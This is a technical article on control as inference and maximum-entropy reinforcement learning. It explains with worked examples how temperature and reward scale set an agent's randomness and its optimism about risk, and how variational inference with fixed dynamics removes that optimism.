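# Temperature, precision and entropy bonuses in goals written as log probabilities

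## How a goal becomes a log probability, and why its scale starts to matter

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical signal, the reward. Most methods add up the reward and try to maximize the total, but some treat reward as the logarithm of a probability. Choosing actions then becomes a problem of statistical inference, in which we assume that everything goes well and infer what the agent probably did. Researchers call this approach control as inference, and the best-known methods based on it are called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, also expresses goals as log probabilities but puts them in a different part of the model.

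In ordinary decision theory, the scale of a goal is only a choice of unit, like metres or feet. But when the goal is a log probability, its scale can change what the agent does, particularly how randomly it acts. Designers set this scale through temperature, precision and entropy bonuses.

### Rewards, policies and the freedom to rescale

At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly by chance, and the agent receives a reward that depends on the state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state. A run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Chance in the environment or in the policy makes the return vary from run to run, so the usual target is the expected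 return, which is the average return over all trajectories, weighted by their probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts from the standard problem of finding the policy with the highest expected return. Many versions also multiply rewards by a discount factor δ for each step of delay, but this doesn't affect what follows.

Take the smallest possible case, one state and two actions. Action A earns a reward of 1 and action B a reward of 2. If the agent picks B with probability p, its expected reward is 1 + p, which is highest at p = 1, so the optimal policy is always to pick B. Now multiply both rewards by 10. The expected reward becomes 10 + 10p, and the optimal policy is still always to pick B. The same holds in a task of a thousand steps, because a constant that multiplies every reward also multiplies every policy's expected return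 and leaves their order alone. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless too, as long as all trajectories have the same length. (If the agent can end the task early, a bonus on every step pays it to stay.)

Decision theory has a general form of this result. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few consistency principles, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These numbers are not unique. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have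 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The second set of numbers is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same person. In general, a utility function u represents the same preferences as any positive affine transformation of it, which is any function a·u + b with a greater than zero. So an option has no absolute utility, at least without further assumptions.

### Entropy and KL divergence

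Two measures from information theory remove some of this freedom. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the negative of the sum of each probability times its logarithm: H(p) = −Σ p log p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.325, and a coin with two heads has zero. A policy's entropy in a state is the entropy of its distribution over actions in that state.

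The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q. Its formula is D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two are the same. The divergence of the 90/10 coin from the fair one is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.368 nats. In the other direction it is 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. The 0.368 is also the gap between the two coins' entropies, 0.693 − 0.325, because KL divergence from an even distribution always equals the shortfall from the greatest possible entropy. A penalty on departing from evenly random behavior is therefore equivalent to an entropy bonus, and different authors have used one or the other.

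### The optimality variable

To turn a reward into a probability, Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to the model at each time step. "Yes" means that the step is optimal, and its probability is proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward for that state and action and α is the temperature. The logarithm of this probability is the reward divided by α, plus a constant. For exp(r/α) itself to be a probability, no reward can be above zero, which is easy to arrange by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. One can also treat the exponentials as weights instead of probabilities.

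Bayes' rule then gives the agent's policy, which is the probability of each action given that the answer is "yes" at every step, starting from an even distribution over actions. In the two-action example with α = 1, the weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 for A and e² ≈ 7.39 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives a policy that picks A about 27% of the time and B about 73%. The table compares this policy with the ordinary one as the rewards change.

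| Rewards for A and B | Ordinary optimal policy | Policy from the optimality variable, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | always B | B 73.1% of the time |
| 101 and 102 | always B | B 73.1% of the time |
| 10 and 20 | always B | B 99.995% of the time |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | always B | B 52.5% of the time |

Adding 100 to both rewards still changes nothing. Multiplying them by 10 removes nearly all the randomness, while dividing them by 10 makes the agent choose almost evenly between the two actions. Raising α has the same effect as scaling down the rewards, because the formula depends only on the ratio r/α. Levine therefore notes that an explicit temperature adds no generality, since the reward can always be multiplied by 1/α instead. In the limit of infinitely large rewards, the problem becomes the ordinary one again. With finite rewards, the policy maximizes expected reward plus an entropy bonus.

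The weights multiply across steps, so in a deterministic environment the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward divided by α. At α = 1, a trajectory that earns one more unit of reward than another is 2.72 times as likely.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the exponential link between reward and probability a modeling assumption, which researchers choose so that the result matches reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Some older methods instead treat the reward itself as if it were a probability. The two actions would then have weights of 1 and 2. Multiplying both by 10 would change nothing, but adding 100 to both would make the agent choose almost evenly between them. So the choice of link determines whether rescaling the rewards or shifting them all by the same amount changes the agent's behavior.

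Active inference encodes goals without an optimality variable. Its agents start with a probability distribution over the outcomes they will observe, biased toward the outcomes they prefer. The logarithms of these probabilities, called log preferences, replace rewards in expected free energy, the score that ranks plans. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) identify how the goal is encoded as the main difference between the two frameworks. Control as inference adds a variable to an otherwise unbiased model of the world, while active inference builds the goal into the model as a bias.

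*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that researchers who apply active inference agents to standard reinforcement learning tasks commonly use the reward signal as the agent's preferred observation.

### What multiplication does to a log probability

Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Multiplying a log probability by a constant c raises the probability to the power c, because c log p = log pᶜ. With c = 2, the three numbers become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These no longer add up to one, so we divide by their sum and get a different distribution of about 78%, 20% and 2%. Adding a constant to the logarithms instead multiplies all three probabilities by the same factor, which the division removes. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Active inference*, where log preferences are defined only up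 to an additive constant.

Whether a different distribution means a different goal depends on how the agent uses it. An agent that maximized its expected log preference would pursue the 60% outcome every time. Doubling the logarithms would not change its choices, because it treats them as an ordinary utility function.

The scale matters to an agent that tries to match the distribution. Sajid and colleagues point out that maximizing reward means spending all one's time in the most rewarding state, while matching a distribution means reaching outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities. If a matching agent has enough control over what happens, it will behave differently under preferences of 60/30/10 than under 78/20/2. If q is the distribution of outcomes that the agent brings about and p is the preferred distribution, then D(q‖p) = Σ q log q − Σ q log p. The second sum is the expected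 log preference, which grows or shrinks with c. The first is the negative entropy of q, which does not depend on c. Both sums are in the same units, and the size of the second relative to the first affects behavior.

In an early numerical example, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) computed shortest routes through a grid for an agent that receives a penalty ρ for each step before it reaches its destination, plus a penalty equal to the KL divergence between its own movements and a random walk. In the ordinary shortest-path problem, any positive penalty per step gives the same routes. In Todorov's version, ρ has to be much larger than the KL penalty. At ρ = 50, the computed path lengths, rounded down, matched the true ones exactly. At ρ = 1, they were almost perfectly proportional to the true lengths but too long, because the KL penalty made up a substantial share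 of the total.

In the same paper, Todorov's translation of ordinary problems into the new form sometimes produced negative costs, which the method did not allow. One remedy was to multiply all the original costs by a positive constant. This changes the costs in the translated problem but leaves the optimal behavior in the original problem the same.

### Where the idea came from

The link between control and inference goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who found in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the past states of a system could also solve control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Todorov introduced a class of problems in which the cost of control is a KL divergence and the central equation, once exponentiated, becomes linear and much easier to solve. Hilbert Kappen had reached a similar result in 2005 for systems that move in continuous time. In *Optimal control as a graphical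 model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) combined the two approaches by writing the whole cost as a single KL divergence. They showed that the best behavior is the system's uncontrolled behavior, reweighted by the exponential of the negative cost. At about the same time, Marc Toussaint adapted methods of approximate inference to planning. In 2010, Brian Ziebart studied the inverse problem of inferring a reward function from observed behavior. Levine's 2018 tutorial put all this work in one notation, which uses the optimality variable. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) still uses the construction to train controllers toward a "reward-tilted" distribution over trajectories, where temperature sets the strength of the tilt.

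In one example from Kappen and colleagues, four blocks stand in a tower at one of four positions on a ring, and the task is to rebuild the tower at the opposite position, moving one block one step at a time. Going left and going right are equally good, so an ordinary planner could always choose left without doing any worse. The optimal controller in this framework gives the two directions equal probability on the first move. Puzzlingly, a controller that always went left first would score worse on the framework's objective, even though it would rebuild the tower just as surely.

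The penalty for always going left is part of the objective that the controller minimizes, on the same footing as the other terms. However, the thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the optimality variable as "a mathematical trick" for making a log-likelihood equal the reward, and Rawat points out that at any temperature above zero the resulting policy falls short of the best one for the original rewards. It is therefore unclear whether randomness is one of the agent's goals or a by-product of how its designers wrote the goal down.

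## How temperature prices randomness against reward

The entropy bonus follows from the goal of finding the policy whose distribution over trajectories is closest to the one that the optimality variable defines, so nobody has to add it to the reward by hand.

### From matching trajectories to an entropy bonus

Take an environment without chance, where the starting state and the actions fix everything that happens. (A random environment needs a correction to the derivation, or the agent will act as if it could influence its own luck.) The target distribution p gives a trajectory with total reward R a probability of exp(R/α)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R/α) over all possible trajectories. The policy π produces its own distribution q, in which a trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Levine minimizes the KL divergence D(q‖p), which is the average of log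 q − log p over the trajectories that the policy produces. With the temperature written in, the derivation has four steps:

1. Since q is a product, log q is a sum: Σ log π(a|s), with one term for each step.
2. The logarithm of the target probability is R/α − log Z.
3. Subtracting and averaging gives D(q‖p) = E[Σ log π(a|s)] − E[R]/α + log Z, where E stands for the average over the policy's trajectories.
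4. In any state, the average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy H there. Multiplying everything by −α therefore gives −α D(q‖p) = E[Σ (r + αH)] − α log Z.

Z depends on the rewards and the temperature but not on the policy. So the policy with the smallest KL divergence also maximizes expected reward plus α times entropy, summed over all steps. This sum is the maximum-entropy objective. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same objective with a discount factor and describes α as controlling the trade-off between reward and entropy.

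The temperature α converts entropy into units of reward. Reward is measured in units such as points or money, and entropy in nats, so α is measured in reward units per nat. At α = 2, choosing between two actions with equal probability (0.693 nats) is worth as much to the agent as 1.386 units of reward. Temperature plays the same role in physics, where free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) builds on this parallel and finds direct analogues of free energy, temperature and fluctuations in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

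Dividing the objective by α gives r/α plus entropy and doesn't change which policy is best. The best policy therefore depends on reward and temperature only through the ratio r/α, however long the task.

### The best policy for a single choice

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short proof of what the best policy looks like when there is only one choice to make. They use a KL penalty, but with an entropy bonus in its place the central identity is

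E[r] + αH(π) = α log Σ exp(r/α) − α D(π‖π*),

where π* gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/α). The left side is the objective. On the right, the first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty that disappears only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy. This rule for turning rewards into probabilities is the softmax. The first term on the right is then the most that the agent can get, counting both reward and priced entropy. It is the soft value of the choice, and people also call the formula log-sum-exp.

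Suppose one action earns 1, the other earns 0, and α = 1. The softmax gives the better action a probability of 0.731 and the worse one 0.269, as it did with the earlier rewards of 1 and 2. The table compares this policy with three others.

| Chance of the better action | Expected reward | Entropy in nats | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.325 | 1.225 | 0.088 |
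| 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.193 | 0.120 |

The total for the softmax policy is 1.313, which is the soft value, log(e + 1). Each number in the last column is the KL divergence of that row's policy from the softmax policy, as follows from the identity.

The best policy stops at 73.1% because, at that point, the entropy gained from a little more randomness only just offsets the reward lost. Moving a small amount of probability from the better action to the worse one always loses 1 unit of reward per unit of probability moved. The entropy gained per unit is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the current probability of the better action. At α = 1, the move is worthwhile when p = 0.9, where the gain is about 2.2 nats, but has no net benefit when p = 0.731, where the gain is 1 nat. The gain per unit grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the best policy includes some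 randomness at any temperature above zero, however bad the other action is, as long as its reward is finite.

With rewards of 10 and 0, the probability of the better action rises to 0.99995, as it did with rewards of 10 and 20. The policy's entropy is 0.0005 nats, so the soft value of 10.00005 is almost entirely reward.

### Sequences of choices

For longer tasks, the agent can work backwards from the end. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the equations for deterministic environments with a finite number of actions. If action a in state s leads to state s′, then

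Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δV(s′) and V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α).

V(s) is the soft value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). An ordinary planner uses the same two equations, except that V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). In the soft version, V(s′) includes the entropy that the agent can still collect after reaching s′, converted into reward at the rate α. The agent therefore treats this entropy exactly like reward when it chooses earlier actions.

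Without discounting, the reward of any complete trajectory minus α times the logarithm of its probability equals the soft value of the state where it starts. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the better action gives 1 + 0.313 and the worse one 0 + 1.313, so both total 1.313. When a trajectory has a lower reward, its lower probability exactly offsets the difference. Nachum and colleagues train with a general form of this equation, adjusting the policy and the values until its two sides agree along sampled paths.

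### What is left at zero temperature

The soft value of n actions is at least the largest of their values and exceeds it by at most α log n. This gap closes as α goes to zero, and Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that the soft equations then become the ordinary ones. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the soft value is already 1.000005 at α = 0.1.

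Several policies often tie for the highest reward. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that, when states and actions are finite, lowering the temperature toward zero selects the tied policy with the smallest total KL penalty. If the penalty measures departure from a uniform policy and every state has the same number of actions, this is the tied policy with the most entropy.

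An entropy bonus doesn't always split probability evenly between actions that earn the same reward. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) gives an example in which one action leads straight to the end and another leads to a state with n further actions. All the routes earn the same reward, and there is no discounting. At temperature α, entropy adds α log n to the value of the state with n actions. The softmax then divides by α, so the temperature cancels out and the agent always takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1). With n = 3, it goes straight to the end a quarter of the time, although an even split between the two first actions would earn just as much. Jhaveri and colleagues' method produces an even split in the limit. It computes the values at a much lower temperature than the one it uses to choose actions, so that future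 entropy no longer affects the choice.

With continuous actions, lowering the temperature may not bring a policy's value any closer to the ordinary optimum. Jhaveri and colleagues imagine an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 only for picking exactly 0.5. A policy that spreads its probability over the interval has zero probability of picking exactly 0.5, so its value stays at 0 as the temperature falls, while the ordinary optimum is 1.

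### Paying for a second option

Above zero temperature, the entropy term can outweigh reward. Suppose an agent has to choose between a room with one action, worth 1, and a room with two actions, worth 0.5 each. An ordinary agent, which maximizes reward alone, always chooses the single-action room.

The soft value of the single-action room is 1, since there is no entropy to collect. The soft value of the two-action room is α log(2 exp(0.5/α)), which simplifies to 0.5 + α ln 2. The two are equal when α = 0.5/ln 2 ≈ 0.72. At any higher temperature, an agent that had to commit to one room would take the two-action room and give up half of its reward. The two actions in that room don't have to lead to different outcomes or teach the agent anything. It is enough that there are two of them. (This depends on using an entropy bonus. A KL penalty for departing from even randomness within each room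 would add nothing to either one, because the two formulations agree only when every state has the same number of actions.)

If the agent chooses the room at random as well, its preference changes gradually with temperature. It enters the two-action room with probability 2/(2 + exp(0.5/α)), which is 21% at α = 0.25, 50% at α ≈ 0.72 and 55% at α = 1. At very high temperatures the probability approaches two thirds, because reward no longer affects which trajectory the agent takes and two of the three trajectories pass through that room.

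The scale of the rewards can therefore reverse the preference between the rooms. At α = 1, the two-action room is worth 1.193 and the single-action room is worth 1. Multiplying the rewards by ten changes these values to 5.693 and 10, which makes the single-action room far better.

### How small bonuses add up

If the agent stays in its room for ten steps, with the same rewards at every step and no discounting, then at α = 1 the two-action room is better by 0.193 per step, or 1.93 in total, and the agent enters it 87% of the time. With fifty steps, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. The agent's first choice becomes almost deterministic because the objective rewards acting randomly afterwards. Counting trajectories gives the same result. Over ten steps, the two-action room allows 1,024 trajectories, each earning 5, while the single-action room allows only one, which earns 10. At α = 1,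 the single trajectory is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as any one of the others, but the 1,024 others together still account for 87% of the probability.

The break-even temperature is still 0.72 here, because reward and entropy grow at the same rate. It changes when the reward comes only once. Suppose the agent can either take a single reward and then have no choices left, or choose freely forever between two actions that earn no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the endless choice is worth α ln 2/(1 − 0.99), or about 69α. Even at α = 0.01, this is about 0.69, so the agent prefers it to a single reward of 0.6.

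*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the best policy with an entropy bonus is guaranteed to be approximately optimal for the original reward, because the entropy of a choice among n actions is at most log n. The loss is at most α log n for a single choice and α log n/(1 − δ) for an endless discounted task, which is a hundred times as much at δ = 0.99. Whether a policy with that loss counts as approximately optimal depends on how large the rewards are.

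In tasks that the agent can prolong, the entropy bonus may remove the incentive to finish. Mohammadpour and colleagues consider a state with one exit and n loops back to itself, where every action has the same negative reward and there is no discounting. If that reward is −1 and α = 1, an agent with one loop leaves with a probability of 63% at each step. With two loops, the probability falls to 26%. With three, each trip around a loop earns an entropy bonus of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which more than offsets the reward of −1, so the value of staying is infinite. Schulman and colleagues make the related point that adding any positive constant to the reward at each step encourages longer episodes.

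Mohammadpour and colleagues also computed the expected time for an agent to cross an n-dimensional grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a penalty of 1 per step, α = 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.99. The expected time became very large above six dimensions. A rough calculation shows why. The agent has 2n possible moves, so a completely random move earns an entropy bonus of 0.4 ln 12 ≈ 0.99 in six dimensions and 0.4 ln 14 ≈ 1.06 in seven. From seven dimensions on, the bonus exceeds the step penalty, so the agent gains by wandering.

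The entropy bonus can also change an agent's route. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) solved a small grid world in which every step gives a reward of −1, the target is the right-hand column and part of the bottom row is a cliff. They fenced off the cliff, so squares next to it offer three moves instead of four. Choosing evenly among the moves therefore earns a bonus 0.29α smaller on those squares than elsewhere. As α rose, the agent's most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. The agent couldn't fall, so the risk of falling cannot explain the detour. With entropy as the only goal, an agent that started on the left tended to head for the top left corner, away from the target.

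### Softmax without the bonus

An agent can also act randomly without giving up reward to have more options. In Boltzmann exploration, a common way to make an agent explore, the agent computes ordinary values, as if it were going to maximize reward from the next step on, and then applies a softmax to those values to choose its action. In the two-room problem, the ordinary values are 1 and 0.5 at every temperature.

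| α | Soft value of the two-action room | Maximum-entropy agent enters it | Agent with a softmax over ordinary values enters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.673 | 21% | 12% |
| 0.72 | 0.999 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 1.193 | 55% | 38% |
| 2 | 1.886 | 61% | 44% |

The agent with a softmax over ordinary values often enters the two-action room, but only by chance, and never more than half the time. The two agents differ much more over fifty steps. At α = 1 the ordinary values are 50 and 25, so the softmax agent almost always chooses the single-action room, while the maximum-entropy agent almost always chooses the two-action room. Haarnoja and colleagues explain that Boltzmann exploration greedily maximizes entropy at the current step, while the maximum-entropy objective maximizes the entropy of the whole distribution over trajectories, so the agent also tries to reach states where it can act randomly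 later.

In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) constructed a case where an entropy bonus leads the agent to a guaranteed loss. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one, and the agent then picks again. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and any other number loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1. An agent without the entropy bonus goes to the good state and earns 1.

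With continuous actions, the entropy of a uniform choice over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width. At α = 1, the good state has a value of about 1 + ln 0.2 ≈ −0.6, because only a narrow range of actions is safe there. The bad state has a value of about −1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.3, because the agent can pick any action. The exact maximum-entropy policy therefore enters the good state only about 42% of the time, compared with about 88% for a softmax over ordinary values. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, it centered its choices on the half that leads to the bad state. They stress that this is the result once learning has converged, so better exploration would not fix it. They also prove that adding states to any task with continuous actions can give the maximum-entropy policy at a chosen state any form, without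 changing the ordinary optimal policy there.

So far the softmax agent has assumed that it will act perfectly after the current step. It could instead expect to keep acting randomly and account for the reward it will lose. Suppose α = 1 and the agent chooses between a room with two actions, worth 1 and 0, and a room with a single action worth 0.8. If it expects to act perfectly, it values the two-action room at 1 and enters it 55% of the time. If it expects to keep using the softmax, it values that room at only 0.731 and enters it 48% of the time. The maximum-entropy agent acts just as randomly inside the room, but it adds the 0.582 nats of entropy to the expected reward, so the randomness raises the room's value to 1.313 instead of lowering it, and the agent enters 63% of the time.

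This distinction matters for training because many algorithms use an entropy term only when they update the policy at the current state and leave it out of the value of future states. Entropy used this way is an entropy cost, while entropy included in the value of future states is an entropy reward. Some experiments on trained agents separate the two. Tang and Agrawal (2018), in *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy-cost method still maximizes a lower bound on the maximum-entropy objective if each update changes the policy only slightly. But the two methods have different optimal policies. The entropy-cost method settles on a softmax over values that average reward under the agent's own random behavior, so in the last example it would value the two-action room at 0.731 and prefer the certain 0.8.

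## How the reward scale changes the agent's attitude to risk

We derived the entropy bonus by assuming that the starting state and the actions determine everything that happens. In most tasks, though, the same action can have different results. If we still infer the agent's actions by assuming that every step was optimal, the policy is random in the same way as before, but it also favors actions that earn a high reward only with luck. How strong this optimism is depends on the reward scale.

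### Exact conditioning when outcomes are random

Let β(s, a) be the probability that every step from now on is optimal if the agent takes action a in state s. Levine computes it backwards from the end of the task. Leaving out constants, the current step is optimal with probability exp(r/α). The chance that the remaining steps are optimal depends on the next state s′, so we average it over the possible next states:

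β(s, a) = exp(r/α) · E[β(s′)].

The soft values are these probabilities on a logarithmic scale, with Q = α log β(s, a) and V = α log β(s′). Taking α times the logarithm of both sides gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)].

If only one next state is possible, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves the undiscounted equation for deterministic environments. If several are possible, the formula exponentiates their values before averaging them, so high values count for more than in an ordinary average.

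How much more depends on α. Take the next-state values as given. As α approaches zero, the term with the largest value dominates the average. Its probability p contributes only α log p, which vanishes, so Q approaches r plus the best possible next value, however unlikely that is. As α grows, exp(V/α) approaches 1 + V/α, and Q approaches r plus the plain average of V. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, give an approximation for the range in between. In terms of rewards, it is

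α log E[exp(V/α)] ≈ E[V] + Var[V]/(2α).

The agent values an uncertain outcome at its average plus a bonus for its variance, and the bonus shrinks as the temperature rises.

### A sure reward against a gamble

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The gamble pays 0.9 on average, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes the sure 1. The table shows what exact conditioning gives instead.

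| α | Value of the gamble | Chance that the agent gambles | Inferred chance of winning the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 49.9% | 54% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 61% |
| 1 | 1.26 | 56% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The preference switches near α = 4. The gamble's variance is 0.81, so under the approximation its value is 0.9 + 0.405/α, which equals 1 at α ≈ 4.05.

An agent at α = 10 slightly prefers the sure reward, but with rewards ten times as large it acts as if α were 1 and prefers the gamble. A larger reward scale therefore makes the agent both less random and more optimistic about luck. Lowering the temperature restores ordinary optimal behavior in a deterministic environment, but when outcomes are random it produces an agent that plans for the best thing that could happen. At α = 0.05, the agent values even a one-in-a-million chance of 1.8 at 1.11, so it prefers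 that chance to a sure reward of 1.

Large losses do little to discourage such an agent. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a small test task called RiskyPath, where a safe path leads to a goal worth 1. A shortcut reaches the goal sooner half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. Suppose arriving sooner earns one extra unit, so the safe path earns 1 and the shortcut earns either 2 or −100. The shortcut's expected reward is −49, but exact conditioning at α = 1 values it at 1.31, more than the safe path. A loss of a million would give the same figure, because exp(−100) is already negligible.

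Freire and colleagues built the task to test algorithms that infer a person's reward function from demonstrations. Many of these algorithms assume that the demonstrator can follow any high-reward trajectory with high probability. In a random environment, these algorithms may wrongly infer that the reward favors the shortcut.

### Why the agent expects to be lucky

Bayes' rule revises the probability of everything the model leaves uncertain, including the outcome of the gamble, as the last column of the table shows. At α = 1, given that the agent gambled and that every step was optimal, the chance that it won is 86%, although the true chance of winning is 50%.

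With this revised chance, the gamble's expected reward is 86% of 1.8, or 1.54. Subtracting the KL divergence of an 86/14 coin from a fair one, which is 0.28 nats, gives the gamble's value of 1.26. Levine describes exact inference in these terms, as assuming that the agent controls the environment's dynamics as well as its own actions and is penalized for departing from the true dynamics. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) says that next states "conspire" under exact inference to make good outcomes more likely.

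*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this optimism bias and uses winning the lottery as its example. If we assume someone won, we can infer that they bought a ticket, but that is no reason to buy one. Planners based on active inference can have the same problem. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that conditioning on reaching a goal favors trajectories where chance events bring the goal about.

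Whether the optimism is a mistake depends on what the agent can control. In the problems that Todorov introduced, the exponential average is correct because the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state and incurs a KL penalty for changing them. That justification doesn't apply to an agent that cannot influence the coin. K-learning, an exploration method, deliberately uses a similar formula for uncertainty about how the world works.

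Some trained models make the same error without any optimality variable. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns to predict actions from recorded trajectories and a requested total reward. Rawat describes a later experiment by Paster and colleagues with a simple gambling task. When the requested reward was high, the model chose risky gambles over the best action, which was safe. More data would not help, because the trajectories with the highest total rewards are the ones where a gamble happened to succeed.

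### Holding the dynamics fixed

The standard repair uses variational inference, which replaces the exact answer with the closest distribution in a restricted family. Levine restricts the family to distributions that an agent could actually produce. With the temperature included, the derivation is as follows:

1. Let q be the distribution over trajectories that the agent produces. It multiplies the true probability of each transition, p(s′|s, a), by the probability of each action, π(a|s). Only the policy π can vary.
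2. The target distribution contains the same transition probabilities, multiplied by exp(R/α), where R is the total reward. They cancel in the KL divergence between q and the target, so the objective is the same as in the deterministic case: expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy.
3. Working backwards, the last choice is a softmax over rewards. At every earlier step, the policy affects the later objective only through the average of V(s′) under the true dynamics. The value of an action is therefore Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

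The entropy bonus remains, and the policy is still a softmax. The optimism disappears because the formula now averages the values themselves instead of their exponentials.

The gamble is then worth 0.9 at every temperature. The agent takes it 47.5% of the time at α = 1 and 27% at α = 0.1, and its choices approach the ordinary optimal policy as the temperature falls. Larger rewards still tend to make the policy less random, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, but they no longer make the agent overestimate its chance of winning.

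No policy can match the exact answer in this example, because that would require a coin that wins 86% of the time. At α = 1, the smallest KL divergence a policy can achieve is 0.19 nats. In a deterministic environment this minimum is zero, so the two methods agree.

Variational inference removes the optimism only if the variational family keeps the true dynamics. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers a common alternative, a mean-field family, which treats groups of variables as independent. Without Levine's restriction to the true dynamics, the best distribution in that family again makes transitions to high-value states more likely than they really are.

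Ziebart had reached the repaired objective in a different way in 2010. An earlier model made a trajectory's probability proportional to exp(R) and left out the probabilities of chance events, so the environment's randomness counted as entropy too. At α = 1, our gamble would be worth 1.95 under that model, more than its prize of 1.8. Ziebart instead used causal entropy, which conditions each action only on the states up to that point. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this removes the bonus for the environment's randomness, so the agent has no reason to seek out states with many chance outcomes.

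### Risk and randomness as separate choices

In exact conditioning, α sets both how strongly the agent is rewarded for acting randomly and how optimistic it is. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate the two. It writes several kinds of inference as the same optimization problem, differing only in which entropies they count. Exact conditioning counts the entropy of both actions and outcomes. Leaving out the entropy of actions gives a policy that maximizes (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where λ is a risk parameter. This policy has no reason to act randomly, but it still favors risky actions that could turn out well. It becomes ordinary reward maximization only as λ approaches zero, whereas exact conditioning fixes λ at 1/α.

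Ito and Kashima keep the true dynamics and a penalty on predictable actions, but they replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order that includes the KL divergence at order 1. The agent avoids risk at orders above 1 and seeks it at orders below 1. As the order approaches zero, the policy becomes the one from exact conditioning. The table applies these methods to the choice between the gamble and a sure 1, with α = 1.

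| Method | Value of the gamble | Chance that the agent gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 1.26 | 56% |
| KL divergence, true dynamics | 0.90 | 47.5% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, true dynamics | 0.54 | 39% |
| No action entropy, λ = 1 | 1.26 | 100% |
| Ordinary expected reward | 0.90 | 0% |

The agent cannot control chance, which is a good reason to hold the dynamics fixed. But its neutral attitude to risk also depends on choosing the KL divergence, because the Rényi methods hold the dynamics fixed too and still give different results for the gamble. The entropy bonus comes from the same conditioning as the optimism, which Rawat calls "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". The inference framework alone gives no reason to treat the two differently. Levine's repair keeps the bonus, while Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues remove it.

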